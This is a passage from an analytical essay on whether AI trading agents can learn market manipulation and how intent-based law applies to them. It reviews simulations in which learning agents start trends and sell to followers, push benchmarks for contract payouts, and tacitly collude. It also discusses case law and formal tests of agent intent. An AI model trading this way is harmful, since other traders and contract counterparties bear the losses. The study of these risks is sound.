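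In both studies the other traders gained. Suppose the manipulator values a unit at 100,000 but pays 102,500 for it, and the seller values it at 101,000. The seller gains 1,500 and the manipulator loses 2,500. Together they are 1,000 worse off, because the unit went to the trader who values it less. The manipulator recovers its loss if the benchmark rises by 62.5 points, and whoever holds the other side of the contract pays for that rise. This agrees with Fox and colleagues' account of who loses when a manipulator has an outside position. Shearer and colleagues add that the background traders, who profit as a group, have no incentive to avoid the manipulator.

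The background traders are crude. They choose prices at random within a range around their own estimates, and they can adapt only how readily they accept the best price on display. Shearer and colleagues warn that many real benchmarks are calculated in more complicated ways, which could make them easier or harder to move. The experiment also gave the agent its contract, so it doesn't show whether an agent would acquire such a position to exploit it.

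### Why recorded prices hide the opportunity

An agent can learn to manipulate only if its training lets it see that its orders move the price. Developers commonly evaluate trading programs by backtesting, which means calculating what a program would have earned at prices recorded in the past:

profit = sum over all periods of (shares held × recorded change in price)

The agent's orders change how many shares it holds but not the recorded prices. Even if it buys a million shares, the next recorded price is the same as if it had bought none. Trying to push the price therefore never earns anything, so training doesn't reinforce it.

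Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, compared the two kinds of training using a genetic algorithm, which starts with random candidates, keeps the most profitable, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, and each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta supplied no trading strategy. The algorithm tried 10,000 lists in each of 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated trading sessions in total.

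The market contained 900 other traders, who forecast the price from its distance to the underlying value, its recent trend and random noise. Following the winning list, the program bought heavily at first and drove the price up. It then mostly stopped buying, but the price kept rising because other traders took the earlier rise as a trend. The program sold its shares to them for more than it had paid.

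Mizuta then ran the same algorithm with the price path held fixed, as in a backtest. This time the winning list mostly bought shares when they traded below their underlying value, which was also the value Mizuta assigned to any shares left at the end. The same reward had produced ordinary value investing.

Mizuta ran the procedure only once, on one set of simulated traders, and argued that a single example was enough to show that such learning is possible. One example reveals little about how often it would happen. Every candidate faced the same traders making the same random choices, so the algorithm could fit its list closely to that one market. The list also contains no general rule that Mizuta could test in other markets. The traders were also unusually easy to lead, because each one's weight on the trend was a random number between 0 and 100, while the weights on value and noise were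 between 0 and 1.

Mizuta concluded that developers need not worry about unintended manipulation as long as their agents learn from backtests. That is right for a backtest without price impact, but a developer who wants realistic trading costs might add a formula for it. The agent would then learn to exploit the formula. If the formula had one of the shapes that Huberman and Stanzl warned about, the agent could learn a profitable round trip, which might or might not also work in the real market.

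Some newer simulators lie between the two kinds. Byrd's *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* describes a simulated exchange that combines recorded orders with simulated momentum traders, value traders and others. The simulated traders can react to a manipulator, though the recorded orders can't. The trading firm Hudson River Trading writes that it built a simulator from historical market data to train an agent that decides when to trade. What an agent could learn about manipulation in such a simulator depends on how much its orders change later prices. An agent that keeps learning on a real exchange after release will always be in a market that responds to its orders.

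### Learning a round trip from noisy prices

Mizuta's manipulator profited from a crowd of trend followers. In their July 2026 study, Tsaknaki and colleagues modelled the market without that crowd, using only a formula for price impact. The trader has 21 steps, must begin and end with no shares, and has no outside position. With *δ*, the exponent of permanent impact, set at 0.1, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 26 percent further, so buying slowly and selling fast can be profitable.

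Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two methods of trading when the numbers in the formula are unknown. The model-based method is given the correct formula and estimates three numbers in it from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each executed at a steady pace. It then calculates the best round trip for those estimates. The learning agent isn't given any formula. It observes the time, its holding and the current price, and trains for 500 rounds. One neural network chooses how much to trade and a second estimates the resulting reward. Training adjusts the first network towards choices for which the second estimates a high reward.

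The researchers tested each strategy in 1,000 new rounds. They repeated the model-based procedure 100 times because its results depended heavily on which orders it used for its estimates. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of cash. Volatility is the size of the random price movement at each step.

| Volatility | Best strategy, true numbers known | Numbers estimated from 500 orders | Numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | Learning agent, 500 rounds |
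|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |
| Middle (0.003) | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| Low (0.002) | 23 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |

At high volatility, the random price movements were so large that even the strategy with the true numbers could easily have made its profit by luck, as could the learning agent. The model-based method lost heavily on average.

At middle volatility the learning agent did better than the model-based method, making a small profit that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The model-based method lost money with 500 orders and roughly broke even with 5,000, although it then had ten times as much data as the agent. Only 5 of the 100 repetitions with 5,000 orders differed significantly from zero, about what chance alone would produce, though Tsaknaki and colleagues count the result as positive.

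At low volatility, the model-based method still lost when it had 500 orders to learn from, but it won with 5,000 because its estimates were then fairly accurate.

The right formula was of little use with bad estimates. At middle volatility, the method estimated *δ* from 500 orders as 0.79 instead of 0.1, so it calculated a strategy suited to a different market. Its average loss was about a hundred times the profit available. The agent skipped the estimation and learned directly which trades were profitable.

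The agent settled on buying for twenty steps and selling everything on the last step. Under the model's formula, a trader who buys at a steady pace and then sells in one block can expect to make at most about 5 ten-thousandths, so the agent had found nearly the right pace. But it started selling too late. Buying for 17 or 18 steps and spreading the sale over the remaining three or four would have roughly doubled the expected profit.

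There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The first is the reward. Buying shares uses up cash, so an ordinary calculation of profit subtracts the price of each purchase. Tsaknaki and colleagues' reward adds it:

reward = price × shares bought − trading cost

This encouraged the agent to buy, and the requirement to finish with no shares forced it to sell at the end. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first and buy back later, which is equally profitable in the model. So the reward and the rules determined much of the strategy. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn a profitable pace of trading from few and noisy observations, but weaker evidence that an agent would discover the pump and dump by itself.

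The other reason is that the high volatility is the realistic one. Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the movements of Microsoft's shares in 2018 and chose the price impact to match measurements of real orders. Their middle and low levels are about a sixth and an eighth as high. At the realistic level, even a trader with the best strategy would need roughly 50,000 round trips before the average profit could be clearly distinguished from chance. A large firm might make that many trades, but the market would have to stay the same throughout.

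Tsaknaki and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can find an existing opportunity for manipulation, sometimes faster than an analyst with the right equations. They don't argue that it creates manipulation where there is no opportunity. Huberman and Stanzl and their critics still disagree about whether lasting price impact in real markets has the shape that Tsaknaki and colleagues assumed.

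### Several agents at once

The agents so far had no other learning agents to deal with. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study what happens when several learn in the same market. Their agents use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which each agent keeps a table estimating what each possible trade will eventually earn in each situation. After every trade, the agent moves the matching estimate towards the actual outcome. It usually makes the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

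In their first study, reported in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2023), Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the agents private information about an asset's value. If every agent trades aggressively on such information, the price soon reflects it and nobody earns much. A cartel would agree to trade less aggressively so that the advantage lasts longer. The agents could not communicate, yet they often earned more than competitive traders would.

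In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 account of this research published by the European Central Bank, Goldstein explains that the extra profits appeared when the market contained either little noise or a lot, but not in between. With little noise, the agents held back because they learned that an aggressive trade could push the price past a threshold, after which the others would trade aggressively too and everyone would earn less. With a lot of noise, the agents had some bad luck when trading aggressively and gave it up for good, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

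Both mechanisms reduced liquidity and made prices less informative. But neither is trade-based manipulation, since the agents moved the price too little rather than too much. A developer who forbade an agent to push prices around would not prevent either mechanism.

The second study is closer to manipulation. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a 2025 working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the agents a planning module, so they could anticipate how a situation would develop as well as react to past results. The market also contained momentum traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. When the asset's underlying value rose, the planning agents bought together until the price was well above it, then sold at the momentum traders' expense as the price came back down. The same scheme works in reverse, with the price falling too far.

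Economists have doubted that people could do this without an explicit agreement, and *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* identifies two obstacles. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each participant would do better to sell before the others, so the plan tends to fail just before it becomes profitable. And if someone refuses to take part and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to retaliate. The agents overcame both obstacles with a series of rules that based their later trading on whether the price had crossed certain levels. Each agent could observe the price, so none needed to send a message.

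Goldstein reports that the simpler agents, which only reacted to past results, did not behave this way. Planning is therefore the important difference, so an agent that seems safe in tests might start to manipulate after an upgrade, even if its reward stayed the same. The result is recent, and Goldstein describes both papers as work in progress. Knowledge at Wharton's October 2026 article *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* is suitably cautious, saying only that AI speculators "could" manipulate such investors.

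*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) tested whether neural-network traders could exploit predictable returns and account for their own effect on prices. They behaved roughly as fully informed rational traders would, but fell short when many of them learned together, because each agent's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from. A strategy that one agent can learn alone, as in Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, may therefore be harder to learn when many agents are learning at once.

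*The Invisible Handshake* (2025) uses mathematics to study when learning agents can keep a financial price drifting above the asset's underlying value without communication or intent. It takes this approach because most earlier evidence on tacit collusion came from simulations, often of shops setting prices. Goldstein considers the interaction of large learning algorithms too complicated for this kind of analysis, so the Wharton group relies on experiments.

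### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein thinks the experiments should carry over to real markets unusually well, because people may behave differently in a laboratory but an algorithm can't detect whether it is in one. This is a fair point, at least for agents as simple as a Q-learning table, but it doesn't address whether the simulated markets resemble real ones. What an agent learns depends on how prices and other traders respond during training, and in these studies the researchers chose those responses.

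The victims in Mizuta's study are trend followers that use fixed rules, so they are as easy to fool in the last of the 15 million sessions as in the first. Real investors who kept losing money to manipulators might stop chasing trends, just as the investors in the takeover example paid less for shares once they knew that manipulators were common. Tsaknaki and colleagues' market has no other traders, so nobody corrects a false price. None of the studies by Shearer, Mizuta and Tsaknaki includes a penalty for getting caught.

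These omissions make manipulation look easier than it is, but others make it look harder. Shearer and colleagues' hand-written manipulator did not take the state of the market into account when choosing how far to shift its prices, and they expect a more sophisticated one could do better. Mizuta's agent could trade only one share at a time. Tsaknaki and colleagues' learning agent had only 500 rounds of practice and three pieces of information.

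The amount of practice an agent needs also affects where it could learn to manipulate. No one could run Mizuta's 15 million sessions with real money, so an agent that needed that many would have to learn in a simulator. Its developer could then check what it had learned before releasing it. But a trading firm could run five hundred rounds on an exchange.

Researchers can't yet tell from trading records how much of this happens in practice because, as Goldstein points out, they have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. All the agents in these experiments also learned to trade from numerical rewards alone, unlike the language models that brokers now connect to customers' accounts.

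### Would everyone call it manipulation?

Some of the disagreement about these results is about words. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the 44 pages of Dou, Goldstein and Ji's first paper. Brown objects that colluding means having a secret agreement, and the paper's own abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou agrees that these are absent but still calls the result collusion, telling Knowledge at Wharton that it happens "without any communication or intention of coordination". Both sides can accept every number in the paper and still disagree, because Dou and Goldstein use the word for profits that competition should have removed, while Brown uses it for a kind of conduct.

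Whether these agents manipulated the market also depends on the definition. Tsaknaki and colleagues use Huberman and Stanzl's, a round trip with a positive expected profit, and their agent's trades meet it. But their model has no underlying value separate from the market price, so there is no way to tell whether the agent made the price less accurate. Pirrong and Yadlin would both want to know that before condemning the trades. Shearer and Rauterberg's agent lost money on its trades, like the trader in B, so it falls outside Huberman and Stanzl's definition, even though it did what the jury thought Mulheren had done for Boesky.

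Some earlier experiments did not test whether agents discover manipulation on their own, because the researchers had specified the manipulative actions in advance. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that in one of them the researchers labelled certain actions honest and others manipulative, and training determined only when the manipulative ones were profitable. This design is useful for studying the effect of fines, but the agent can't discover a kind of manipulation that its developers haven't already thought of.

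The planning agents are the hardest to classify. They start buying after the asset's value has risen, and until the price reaches the new value they are doing what the buyer in trade C did. Only their purchases after that point make the price less accurate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji know when the price passes the underlying value because they set that value, but someone watching the same purchases on a real exchange would have to estimate it.

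## What does a ban based on intent forbid?

Trades B and D consist of the same orders, placed at the same times, and both raise the closing price by thirty cents. The trader in B wants a larger payout from a contract, while the fund in D wants shares. If only B is wrong, the obvious solution is an intent-based ban, which forbids a trade because of the purpose behind it. American law mostly relies on such bans.

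### Purpose in the statutes

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act describes conduct so broadly that almost any trading fits, but it forbids that conduct only when done "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". That clause fits someone who buys conspicuously to attract other buyers and then sells to them. It fits trade B badly, because that trader needs only a high closing price and wouldn't mind if nobody else bought a share.

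Prosecutors can avoid this problem by using Section 10(b), the general ban on manipulative or deceptive devices, which doesn't mention inducing others to trade. But purpose still matters, because a manipulation charge usually requires scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind. The SEC defines scienter as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud", which is partly circular because it explains manipulation by an intent to manipulate.

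The rule against spoofing also depends on intent. Spoofing means placing orders one plans to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and other derivatives, has forbidden bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Honest traders cancel orders all day as prices change, so a cancelled order proves little, and the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing it. That intent is easy to define because the only question is whether the trader was willing to let the order execute. Intent is harder to define in trade-based manipulation, where the trader always means to buy and the dispute is about why.

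Older commodities law asks for more than a state of mind. Under the traditional standard, the government has to prove four things:

1. The defendant was able to influence market prices.
2. An artificial price existed.
3. The defendant caused it.
4. The defendant specifically intended to cause it.

An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. *Revolution in Manipulation Law* (Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, 2013) quotes the judge and scholar Frank Easterbrook, who objected that people demand what they demand, whatever their reasons, so nobody can separate real demand from artificial demand. The trader in B did buy the shares. If the purpose of the purchase makes the demand artificial, the second requirement adds nothing to the fourth. The paper reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets,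 had won only one case in 37 years under this standard, although it had settled many.

### Fischel and Ross's three conditions

Fischel and Ross, who wanted the law to drop the concept of manipulation, nevertheless gave one of the clearest definitions of it. They looked for an objective definition and didn't find one. Anyone who posts an attractive price induces others to trade, for example, so inducement cannot be the test. What remained was profitable trading with bad intent, and they required three conditions to hold together:

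1. The trader intends to move the price in a certain direction.
2. The trader does not believe the price would move that way without the trade.
3. The profit comes solely from the trader's ability to move the price, and not from valuable information.

The fund in trade D doesn't meet the first condition, because it expects its purchases to raise the price but would rather they didn't. The buyer in trade C, who has worked out that a $50 share is worth $60, meets none of the conditions. This buyer wants the price to stay low until the buying is finished, believes it will eventually rise anyway, and profits from research.

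The word "solely" in the third condition leaves a gap, because on a literal reading a trader who profits partly from information is not a manipulator. Chakraborty and Yılmaz's insider, who trades against private information to mislead others, profits from both the information and the deception. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's planning agents also owed part of their profit to information, since they started buying when an asset's value rose.

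Fischel and Ross worried instead about proof. The first two conditions describe what the trader thinks, and the third depends on what the trader knows. Order records show neither, so a court would have to infer them from trades that look like honest ones, and honest traders who feared a wrong verdict would trade less. Fischel and Ross saw no reason to accept this harm, because they expected manipulators to lose money and give up even without a ban. That expectation fails when the trader has an outside position, so a ban might do more good than harm, but violations would still be hard to prove.

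### Proof comes from what traders say

The case of John Mulheren shows how much a ban based on intent depends on evidence from outside the order book. Mulheren bought 75,000 Gulf & Western shares on the morning when Boesky and Icahn sold theirs back to the company. He was convicted at trial on the theory that anyone who trades solely to affect a price violates Section 10(b). Judge McLaughlin's opinion in *United States v. Mulheren* (1991) expressed misgivings about this theory but assumed for the sake of argument that it was right. The appeals court reversed the conviction because the prosecutors had not proved that Mulheren traded solely to affect the price.

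The prosecutors' best evidence was Boesky's remark that it would be great if the stock traded at $45, to which Mulheren replied, "I understand." McLaughlin found the exchange ambiguous, and thought the case would have been easier if Boesky had plainly asked Mulheren to push the price up to $45. The prosecutors never asked Boesky at trial what he had meant, or whether he had told Mulheren about his own stake. Mulheren also had an innocent reason to buy, since he had sold 25,000 borrowed shares the evening before and would soon have to buy as many. The size of his purchase also suggested a purpose other than raising the price, because he bought 25,000 shares when 5,000 would have been enough to lift it from $44.875 to $45.

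McLaughlin also counted the loss that Mulheren's firm made on the shares as a sign of innocence, since manipulators seek a profit. This reasoning fails as a general rule, because the trader in B also loses money on the shares. It has some force in Mulheren's case because he had no contract of his own that gained from the higher price, and the prosecutors had no evidence that Boesky paid him.

Donald Koch, an investment adviser who put clients' money into small community banks, left a much better record. In 2009 he worried that clients who checked their accounts online would see losses. On September 30, his firm bought nearly 2,000 shares of High Country Bancorp, most of them in the final four minutes of trading. Nobody else traded it that day. The stock closed at $23.50 and never traded above $20 again that year. On December 31, the firm made similar late purchases of High Country and two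 other banks.

Koch said he was honestly trying to buy stocks that rarely trade. The SEC conceded that some of the trading, taken alone, was consistent with that explanation. But in an email, Koch had told the trader who placed the orders to get the last High Country trade as near to $25 as possible "without appearing manipulative". In recorded calls, he said to do whatever it took to get High Country above $20, and to "pop" another stock to $9.05. In *Koch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the finding of manipulation in an opinion by Judge Henderson, but struck down part of the penalty because it applied a newer law retroactively.

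In one of the December attempts, Koch wanted the shares of Cheviot Financial to close above $8, but he failed. Someone else's trade set the close at $7.39, and the last of Koch's orders arrived seconds after the market had shut. The court held that the failure didn't matter because the law requires intent and not success. An intent-based ban can therefore cover an attempt that didn't move the closing price, and the court doesn't have to work out what the price would otherwise have been.

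The same orders from an adviser who never explained them might have gone unpunished. The ban therefore mostly catches people who write down what they are doing, which is a serious weakness. In *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, Beville and Rahill (2025) describe manipulation through trading alone as particularly hard to prove, and say that prosecutors often look for other charges. The legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher has proposed giving more weight to a trade's effects.

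### Wanting a different price or a false one

Even if a trader fully admits their intent, it may still be unclear whether they manipulated the market, because a trader can want the price to move and also believe that the new price would be right. This was the issue in the CFTC's suit against the trading firm DRW and its founder, Donald Wilson.

In 2011, DRW held futures contracts based on interest rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other a floating one. Each day the exchange set the contract's settlement price partly from bids placed in a fifteen-minute window, including bids that nobody accepted. That price determined how much one side of the contract owed the other that day. According to JD Supra, DRW placed bids in the window over seven months, and the CFTC alleged that it did so to raise the payments it received. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* puts the alleged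 profit at $20 million or more.

The CFTC argued that it was manipulative to bid in order to raise the settlement price and benefit other positions, even if the bids reflected fair value. Under this theory, the government could prove that a price was artificial by proving that someone had tried to influence it. Judge Richard Sullivan, who heard the case without a jury, found that the theory had "no basis in law or logic" and ruled for DRW in November 2018.

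National Law Review reports that DRW bid as it did because it had noticed a difference in value between the exchange's contract, which was cleared, and an uncleared swap with the same terms. Clearing means that a clearing house stands between the two parties and handles their payments. Sullivan agreed that the contract and the swap were not equivalent, and found no evidence that the settlement prices were too high. According to *DRW Decision Presents Significant Interpretation of CFTC Authority* (Spafford and Stanaway, 2018), the government had to show an intent to create an artificial price, and an intent to affect the price was not enough.

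This makes the ban narrower and fairer, but also harder to apply. To decide whether DRW wanted a false price, the judge had to consider what DRW thought the contract was worth and whether that belief was reasonable, even though an intent-based ban was supposed to avoid arguments about the right price. Yadlin's example of General Motors, which wanted to lower a share price it thought was too high, raises the same difficulty.

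Millar and Pantano, who defend companies against manipulation charges, draw a more radical conclusion in *Open Market Manipulation* (2019). They argue that other traders can learn from an open-market order only that somebody is willing to buy or sell a certain amount at a certain price. If that person really is willing, the order contains nothing false, whatever the motive. In their view, only an artificial price could mislead anyone, so the government should always have to prove that the price was artificial. They argue that punishing the motive alone would turn regulators into "Thought Police", and compliance officers could do little except record a trade's purpose in advance and hope that regulators believed it.

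Thel would reply that a purchase also suggests the buyer was trying to get a good price, which is untrue of someone who deliberately overpays. Both sides agree about what the trader did and wanted, but they disagree about whether a buyer implicitly claims to want a low price.

### A trader with two reasons

Many traders have more than one reason for a trade. A court dealt with this most directly in the case of Neil Phillips, who ran the London hedge fund Glen Point Capital.

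In October 2017, when a dollar bought about 14 South African rand, the fund paid around $2 million for a barrier option that would pay $20 million if the rate fell below 12.50 rand, even for a moment, before January 2. Phillips expected the rand to strengthen after a party leadership election in December, and it did, but the rate stopped at 12.52. At about two in the morning on December 26, with only Asian markets open, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to start selling dollars for rand, saying that the "aim" was to trade through 12.50. The first $275 million of sales did not push the rate that low, but it touched 12.499 after sales reached $725 million, in less than an hour. Phillips then told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price.

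This is trade B on a very large scale. The purchases of rand raised the payout on an outside position, and the rate soon went back to 12.545. A jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud. His alleged purpose was to deceive whoever had to pay out on the option, and that party turned out to be a unit of the American bank Morgan Stanley.

Phillips argued in his defence that the trades had a second purpose. Once the option paid out, the fund would no longer gain from a stronger rand, and buying rand would replace that exposure. The trial judge had told the jury that if a trader has both a legitimate reason and an intent to mislead, the trades are manipulative unless the trader would have made them at the same time and in the same manner for the legitimate reason alone. Phillips argued on appeal that a conviction should require the jury to find that deception was his only purpose.

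In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit rejected that argument and upheld the conviction. A defendant who trades for several reasons can still be guilty of fraud, and a rule requiring a single purpose would be easy to evade. The evidence against the innocent explanation was also strong. A few hours after the trades, Phillips told a colleague that they would have to start reversing them. Phillips had also told the banker to sell at whatever price buyers offered, which one of the fund's traders had never known him to do.

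To see how this "but-for" test works, suppose the fund in trade D also holds the contract from trade B. It needs 10,000 shares and has promised to buy them at the close. If it buys 10,000, it has done nothing wrong, even if its manager welcomes the payout. If it buys 15,000 because the extra 5,000 will push the price further, its trading counts as manipulation under the test. The same is true of a fund that would have bought in the morning but waited until the last five minutes to get a better payout. The order records look the same as those of a fund that needed 15,000 shares or had good reason to wait, so the court must find out what the trader would have done without the contract.

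The but-for test also has a loophole. A fund that knows it must buy heavily at the close could first acquire a contract whose payout depends on the closing price. Its share purchases would pass the test because it had already planned them, even though the other party to the contract would lose as much as in trade B. Other rules might cover the purchase of the contract, but this test applies only to the trades that move the price.

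Phillips's lawyers pointed out that traders also conceal things for ordinary reasons. Someone with a large order often splits it up so that others won't see how much they want to buy. The Second Circuit answered that this is not a crime without an intent to defraud and a purpose to disobey the law. The jury instructions had also separated purpose from foresight, so it wasn't enough that Phillips knew the trades would affect the exchange rate. The same distinction protects the fund in D.

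By December 28, two days after the trades and five days before the option expired, the rate had fallen to 12.2678. Unless the trades had some lasting effect, the option would have paid $20 million without them. Under an intent-based ban this doesn't matter, just as it didn't matter that Koch failed with Cheviot. Someone who cares mainly about harm may find this odd.

### Where the law stands

The Second Circuit also held that the government did not have to prove an artificial price. In 2010 Congress had amended the Commodity Exchange Act to add a prohibition, modelled on Section 10(b), under which an intent to defraud is enough. The older prohibition remains and still requires an artificial price.

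DRW's victory now offers less protection, because the CFTC had sued under the older standard. Today the agency could try to avoid the argument about settlement prices by alleging fraud. It would then have to prove intent to deceive, and a firm that sincerely thought its bids reflected the contract's value would have a good defense. No court in these four cases decided whether that defense would be enough.

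The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for June 22 shows that it declined to hear Phillips's appeal, so the conviction stands. The Court refused without comment, which doesn't endorse the ruling, although Lambert (2026) wrote in *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* that the Court had "fully backed" it. By then, Phillips was mainly arguing about whether American law could reach trades made abroad, not about intent. Other federal appeals courts remain free to disagree with the Second Circuit. As Fox and colleagues point out, the Supreme Court also wrote in 1985 that "manipulative" conduct under Section 10(b) requires a misrepresentation. If a genuine purchase never misrepresents anything, as Millar and Pantano believe, Section 10(b) doesn't cover trade-based manipulation.

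### The four test trades

The table applies three versions of the ban to the test trades. Trade A, buying on the exchanges and selling elsewhere at a better price, has two rows because its description doesn't include the trader's plan. The last column uses the test from Phillips's trial as if it applied to shares.

| Trade | Section 9(a)(2): meant to induce others to trade | Fischel and Ross's three conditions | But-for test |
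|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the trader bought in order to raise the price and sell to people it misled | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| A, if the trader bought for other reasons and then found a better price elsewhere | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| B, pushing up the close for a contract | probably allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| C, buying on good research | allowed | allowed | allowed |
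| D, buying at the close because the fund needs shares | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Most people would want these answers, apart from Section 9(a)(2)'s trouble with B. The ban separates B from D, which no rule based on the orders alone could do, and it permits useful trading. In trade A, the verdict depends on a plan that only the trader knows.

A ban based on intent can work for people even when nobody else can check whether they are following it. The trader in B knows why they placed the orders just before the close, and so knows that the ban applies. The Second Circuit also relied on what the defendant knew when Phillips argued that the law had given no fair warning. A vague prohibition is less unfair if it requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, and Phillips had passed an exam that covered manipulation.

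An AI agent may not be in this position. Koch and Phillips each revealed their purpose in the instructions they gave someone else. A customer who tells an AI agent to get a stock above $20 by the close does the same. But a customer can also ask the agent for 5,000 shares at the close without mentioning a contract held at another firm, in which case the agent is making trade D and the customer trade B. And nobody told Shearer and Rauterberg's agent to move the benchmark. It learned to do so because its reward included the payout. Whether it intended the result depends on which formal definition of intent one applies to a program.

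## How can intent be tested in a trading agent?

An order placed by an AI agent can reflect the intent of the developer who trained it, the user who gave it a goal, or the agent itself, if a program can intend anything. When the developer or the user wants the manipulation, the law needs little adjustment. Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that someone who uses a program to commit a crime is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool. This principle covers a customer who holds the contract in trade B and tells an agent to buy heavily just before the close.

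But sometimes an agent manipulates a market without anyone intending it to. Mizuta supplied a simulated market and a profit score, and the program learned by itself to start a trend and sell to the traders who followed it. Suppose a developer trains an agent this way to make a profitable product, and a customer uses it to grow some savings. Neither intends manipulation, so a ban based only on their intentions would not forbid what the agent does. Accomplice law wouldn't cover them either because, as Ashton explains, a person can be guilty of assisting a crime only if someone else commits one, and a program cannot commit a crime.

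A court in Singapore has already had to look for the intent behind a trading program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton describes, a cryptocurrency exchange lost its price data, and a market maker's program traded at about 250 times the going rate. To decide whether the market maker had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges considered what its programmer knew when setting that price nine months earlier. They could do this because the programmer had chosen the price by hand, which doesn't happen when a program learns its strategy, even if the finished program is just as predictable.

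A developer who should have foreseen the manipulation may have been negligent, but scienter requires more than carelessness. The lawyer Joe Hall, in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), writes that the law of manipulation was "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". If no such actor exists, trade B is just a purchase of shares. A test of the agent's own intent would fill part of this gap. It would also make it harder for an owner who could have run the test to plead ignorance, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

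### Intent and incentive

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, studied how systems such as chatbots and content recommenders might manipulate people without their designers' intending it. They found that definitions of manipulation draw on four aspects:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour increases the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system acts on that incentive systematically, and not by accident.
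- **Covertness:** the people affected don't realise what the system is doing.
- **Harm:** the behaviour leaves them worse off.

Covertness does little to distinguish the four test trades, because other traders don't know why the trader in B, the researcher in C or the fund in D is buying. Harm doesn't distinguish B from D, because the same false closing price hurts the same third parties. That leaves incentive and intent. Incentive differs between B and D, because the trader in B gains from a higher close while the fund in D pays for it.

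Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive to manipulate doesn't show that a system is manipulating, because the system may never learn to act on it. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes buy heavily before the close only to see what happens, and calling that manipulation seems too strict. But they also report that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

### Reading the reward function

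The reward function is the easiest place to look, because the developer wrote it. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, define three kinds of trader entirely by their rewards. Their manipulator receives a bonus whenever it changes its position:

bonus = *κ* × |new holding − old holding|

Here a holding of 0 means not invested, 1 means fully invested, and *κ* sets the size of the bonus. The manipulator also gives little weight to later profits. Aldridge and colleagues call this a stylized proxy for wash trading and for front-running, which is trading ahead of someone else's order. They trained the agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies.

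Anyone who can read the formula can check for the bonus, but it is a poor guide to manipulation. The agents trained on recorded prices, so the supposed manipulator could not move them. Some exchanges also pay honest market makers rebates that reward turnover in much the same way.

A more serious problem is that checking the reward for a manipulation bonus would miss an agent that learns to manipulate when trained only to make a profit. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) reports that an agent in a simulated market, trained with a bonus for completing manipulation cycles, ran 8 to 10 of them and made a profit of 43 percent. When retrained with a reward for its final return alone, it ran 6 to 11 cycles and made 51 percent. The bonus had only sped up the training.

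*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) found a similar problem in a mathematical model where trades do move prices. Traders whose only goal is profit, with no manipulator's bonus, learn to buy after a rise because trend followers are about to push the price further. When they all do this, spells of falling prices last longer.

A developer can also trace how the reward depends on the agent's orders. In trade B, the order affects the closing price, which affects the contract, which affects the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under its definition of intent, an agent can intend an outcome only if such a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its reward. A developer can therefore rule out intent where there is no such path. For example, an agent that knows only a backtest cannot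 intend to move the prices in it.

Finding a path proves much less. The fund in D also has one, because its order raises the closing price, which determines what it pays. Almost any agent large enough to move a price will have one.

### If the price were going to rise anyway

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, proposed a definition based on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, an agent that takes an action intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to take that action had the outcome been assured anyway. More precisely, some alternative action must satisfy

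expected reward of the chosen action ≤ expected reward of the alternative, with the outcome held at the value the chosen action would have given it

In trade B, the trader loses $5,000 on the shares and gains $30,000 on the contract. In trade D, suppose the fund overpays by $5,000 but would lose $50,000 if it broke its promise to invest at the close.

| | Buys at the close | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy, but the close rises by $0.30 anyway |
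|---|---|---|---|
| Trade B | $25,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Trade D | −$5,000 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |

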